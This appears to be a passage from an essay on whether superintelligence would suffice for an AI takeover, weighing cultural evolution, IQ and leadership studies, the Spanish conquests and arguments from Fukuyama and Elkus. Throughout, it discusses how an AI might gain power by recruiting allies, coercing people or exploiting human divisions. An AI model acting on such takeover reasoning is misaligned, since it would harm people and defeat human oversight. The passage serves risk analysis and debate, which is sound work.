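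Henrich's other evidence is about how many people can learn from one another. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania's roughly 4,000 people had only about 24 kinds of tool and no longer fished or made bone tools. People on the mainland across the strait had nearly all of those tools and hundreds more. Henrich thinks the island had too few people to keep difficult skills alive, though evidence from a single island can't rule out other causes.

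He and Michael Muthukrishna tested the idea in a laboratory with 100 people. Each participant had to copy a picture using complicated software, then write advice for the next "generation". Some could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone who had five teachers did better than everyone who had one. The two groups were presumably about equally intelligent, so the difference came from how many people they could learn from.

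Learning from others also takes a certain kind of brain. In 1931 two American psychologists began raising a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and she never learned to speak. Apes can't use most of what we know even when we offer it to them. A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore accept Henrich's history and argue that a difference in mental ability allowed our ancestors to accumulate knowledge. Henrich answers that other conditions were also necessary, including hands that could use tools, large groups and a climate that changed at a suitable rate.

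Henrich also thinks humans may have replaced a cleverer species. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who spread across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago, but lived in smaller groups. But we don't know which species was more intelligent, and brain size is only weakly related to IQ. Henrich himself puts the correlation at 0.24, so brain size accounts for about 6% of the differences in IQ.

### What an AI would inherit

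An AI stranded at Cooper's Creek would know how to prepare nardoo, because people have written the method down. Patel raised a broader version of this objection with Henrich. He said an AI can copy everything it knows, so it doesn't have to spend twenty years teaching its young. There could be billions of copies, each able to learn from all the others, and by comparison humans might be as isolated as the Tasmanians were.

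Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the "collective brain", his term for a population whose members learn from one another, but said he had no strong opinions about how far this would go. He worried that AIs might copy one another too faithfully, because many human inventions began as copying mistakes. AIs might also lack the wars, epidemics and bad harvests that force people to try something new. Patel suggested running many different versions of an AI, and Henrich accepted that this might solve the problem of sameness.

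If Henrich is right about how humans came to dominate, a lone genius is less frightening, but a large population of connected AIs, like the one Karnofsky describes, would be strong in the same way that humans were. Copying an AI doesn't remove the need for trials, though, because a thousand copies can share the lessons of a failed bribe only after one of them has attempted it.

A superintelligence might also need less help from others than we do. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) concludes that learning from others becomes established only among agents of middling ability, because the least able have nothing reliable to teach and the most able can learn mostly on their own. But ability here is relative to the difficulty of the environment, so an AI that could work out for itself how to cook nardoo might still be a beginner at governing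 a continent.

### Do the cleverest people gain the most power?

People who score higher on intelligence tests earn more on average. Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years, and a Macmillan psychology textbook gives the correlation between their test scores and later income as 0.30. The scores therefore account for about 9% of the variation in income (0.30 squared). If scores and income both follow a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 130 will earn more than a person of average IQ about two times in three. In chess, a lead of only about 125 rating points over an opponent gives a player a similar expected score.

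Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, examined 48,558 people in the United States and Britain and found no point beyond which higher ability scores seemed to become useless or harmful. For most outcomes, a straight line described the relationship between scores and outcomes about as well as any curve.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) may seem to conflict with this. The study covered 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

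But the Swedish study measured how clever the highest earners are, while Brown and his colleagues measured how well clever people do. If the very highest incomes come mostly from luck, such as joining a small company just before it grows enormous, the top 1% will contain many lucky people of moderate ability, even though every extra point of ability still improves a person's chances. The same may be true of public office. According to Linköping University (2023), the Swedish study found no link between ability and differences in prestige among doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament.

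Income and office are also imperfect measures of how much intelligence helps someone who wants power. Many very intelligent people would rather do mathematics than hold office, and they lower the correlation between intelligence and these measures even though they never sought power. The AI in a takeover scenario, by contrast, wants control and spends all its effort on getting it.

### Too clever to lead

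In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed a reason why the cleverest person in a group might not lead it. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain his model and test it. It assumes that people can follow a leader's arguments only if they are at most one standard deviation less intelligent than the leader. Anyone more intelligent than the leader is a likely critic. The leader's influence is the share of the group who can follow, minus the share who are cleverer:

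influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

Here z is how many standard deviations the leader is above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For a leader of average intelligence, 34% of the group can follow and 50% are cleverer, so influence is −16%. At 1.2 standard deviations above average, 31% can follow and 12% are cleverer, so influence is 19%. At three standard deviations, hardly anyone is cleverer, but only 2% can follow. Influence peaks at z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.19. For office workers with an average IQ of 106, the ideal leader's IQ is therefore about 124.

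Antonakis and his colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers from 2,905 people who worked with them, but had intelligence scores for only 171 of the managers. Ratings of good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The predicted peak was 124, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

These ratings record what colleagues thought of a manager, and the researchers warn against taking them as a measure of results. They cite Simonton's finding that historians' ratings of American presidents correlate at 0.55 with estimates of the presidents' intelligence, although the brightest presidents tended to win their elections narrowly. Intelligence may help more with using power than with winning it. But the intelligence estimates come from historical records, and a successful president may look cleverer in hindsight.

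The model also assumes that very clever leaders can't simplify what they tell people without seeming condescending or naive. As the researchers acknowledge, the peak disappears if leaders can do this, and more intelligence then always means at least a little more influence. Language models already explain the same idea differently to a child and a professor, so Simonton's limit probably wouldn't apply to a superintelligence.

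### Why human scores are a poor guide to other minds

When everyone in a study has a similar level of some ability, the ability will seem to matter less than it does. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If a correlation is r in the whole population, and scores in the group under study are only u times as spread out, the correlation in that group will be:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with success across the population, but we study only surgeons, whose intelligence scores vary a third as much. The correlation falls to about 0.19, although an extra point helps a surgeon as much as it helps anyone else.

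All humans may be like the surgeons when compared with the full range of possible minds. The modest link between IQ and income, which Grace uses in her argument, therefore doesn't show whether a far greater lead in intelligence would bring only modest power or much more. The formula assumes that the same straight line continues outside the group, and nobody has data on minds beyond the human range.

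The curve fitted to these results is misleading outside the range of the data. The managers' IQs ran from about 82 to 146, and if the scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 managers were above 130. The researchers used a formula with a squared term, so a curve that rises and then levels off must eventually fall. Extending it to an IQ of 200 would absurdly place a leader roughly nine standard deviations below the best rating.

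IQ means little far above the human range, because the scale ranks people against one another. A score of 145 marks roughly the top 0.1%. A score of 250 would mark one person in about 10^23, but only about 10^11 people have ever lived. Ball's child with an IQ of 1,000 is a useful thought experiment, but no test could give anyone that score.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Conquest seems to offer better evidence, because small groups have sometimes beaten empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while his army of tens of thousands camped nearby.

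There is no good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, guns and horses, and they benefited from local allies, disease and civil war. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the final siege. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had only just won a civil war, which followed the death of the previous emperor, probably from a European disease.

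Cortés's skill at planning clearly mattered, at least against an opponent with the same weapons. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, to arrest Cortés with about three times as many men as Cortés could bring against him. Cortés bribed some of Narváez's men, attacked at night in the rain, captured Narváez and recruited most of his army. Eight years later Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

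Intelligence had limits even then. While Cortés was away dealing with Narváez, the deputy he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés lost more than half his Spanish soldiers while escaping. He recovered because the Tlaxcalans took him in when they could have killed him. He had been clever enough to see how useful their hatred of the Aztecs could be, but that hatred existed before he arrived.

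The conquerors also had practice, since Spaniards had been fighting in the Caribbean for over 25 years. A 1517 expedition to the Mexican coast had lost about half its men. Pizarro had made two earlier voyages down the coast towards Peru, and he knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage. Their victories give an exaggerated idea of how often a few hundred men could conquer an empire, because we mostly forget the expeditions that failed.

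This history fits the weak version of the sufficiency claim much better than the strong one. A small force won by finding allies, learning about its opponents and surviving its mistakes. An AI might find allies too, because people are at least as divided as the Aztecs' neighbours were. It also can't catch diseases. It seems that people could repeat Atahualpa's mistake, too. He knew the Spaniards were coming but let them cross the mountains because 168 men didn't look dangerous.

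### Water pipes and wars

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that a lack of intelligence isn't what holds most societies back. An engineer from a leading AI company had suggested that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that we already know how to build a water system, but residents don't want to pay for it, unions fear for jobs, shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up their streets, and armed gangs profit from selling water. A superintelligence might understand these obstacles, he writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

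Some people have overcome such problems, though. When Ek Sonn Chan took over the waterworks in Phnom Penh in 1993, the city was losing about 70% of its water to leaks and theft. He replaced corrupt staff, put in meters and made powerful people pay, including a general who held a gun to his head. By the late 2000s, losses had fallen to about 6%. Much of the improvement came from political skill, since his engineering was ordinary, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have this skill. But Ek also had foreign money, the prime minister's support and more than ten years. An AI would have to obtain equivalents, as the weak version says it would.

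Fukuyama is writing about economic growth and public services, which need the cooperation of many people. Someone seizing power needs the cooperation of far fewer, and can threaten shopkeepers instead of persuading them.

Adam Elkus argues from war in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), using the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the way faulty information, breakdowns and other people spoil plans. His main example is Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in secret with a few advisers. Putin needed to know who would resist and who would collaborate, but informants, spies and officers each passed on what their superiors wanted to hear. Elkus thinks an AI giving orders through people it can't supervise would have the same problem, and that people would also cheat it, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they worked together to trick the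 companies' software into raising fares.

Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover stories. An AI could avoid some of Putin's mistakes by reading intercepted messages itself, and copies of it would have no careers to protect by flattering it. It also wouldn't need to control everyone. Elkus cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that criminals already steal huge sums, blackmail people and break into important systems entirely over the internet. They succeed despite plenty of friction, although their crimes are much smaller than a takeover and they can choose easy victims.

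Friction would also slow the people trying to stop an AI. Elkus points out that American health officials, with vast resources, failed to get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he asks why a superintelligence would find people easier to direct. But those officials were defending people against a threat, and they needed nearly everyone's cooperation. A government trying to shut down a dangerous AI might face the same resistance, especially if millions of people relied on it for work.
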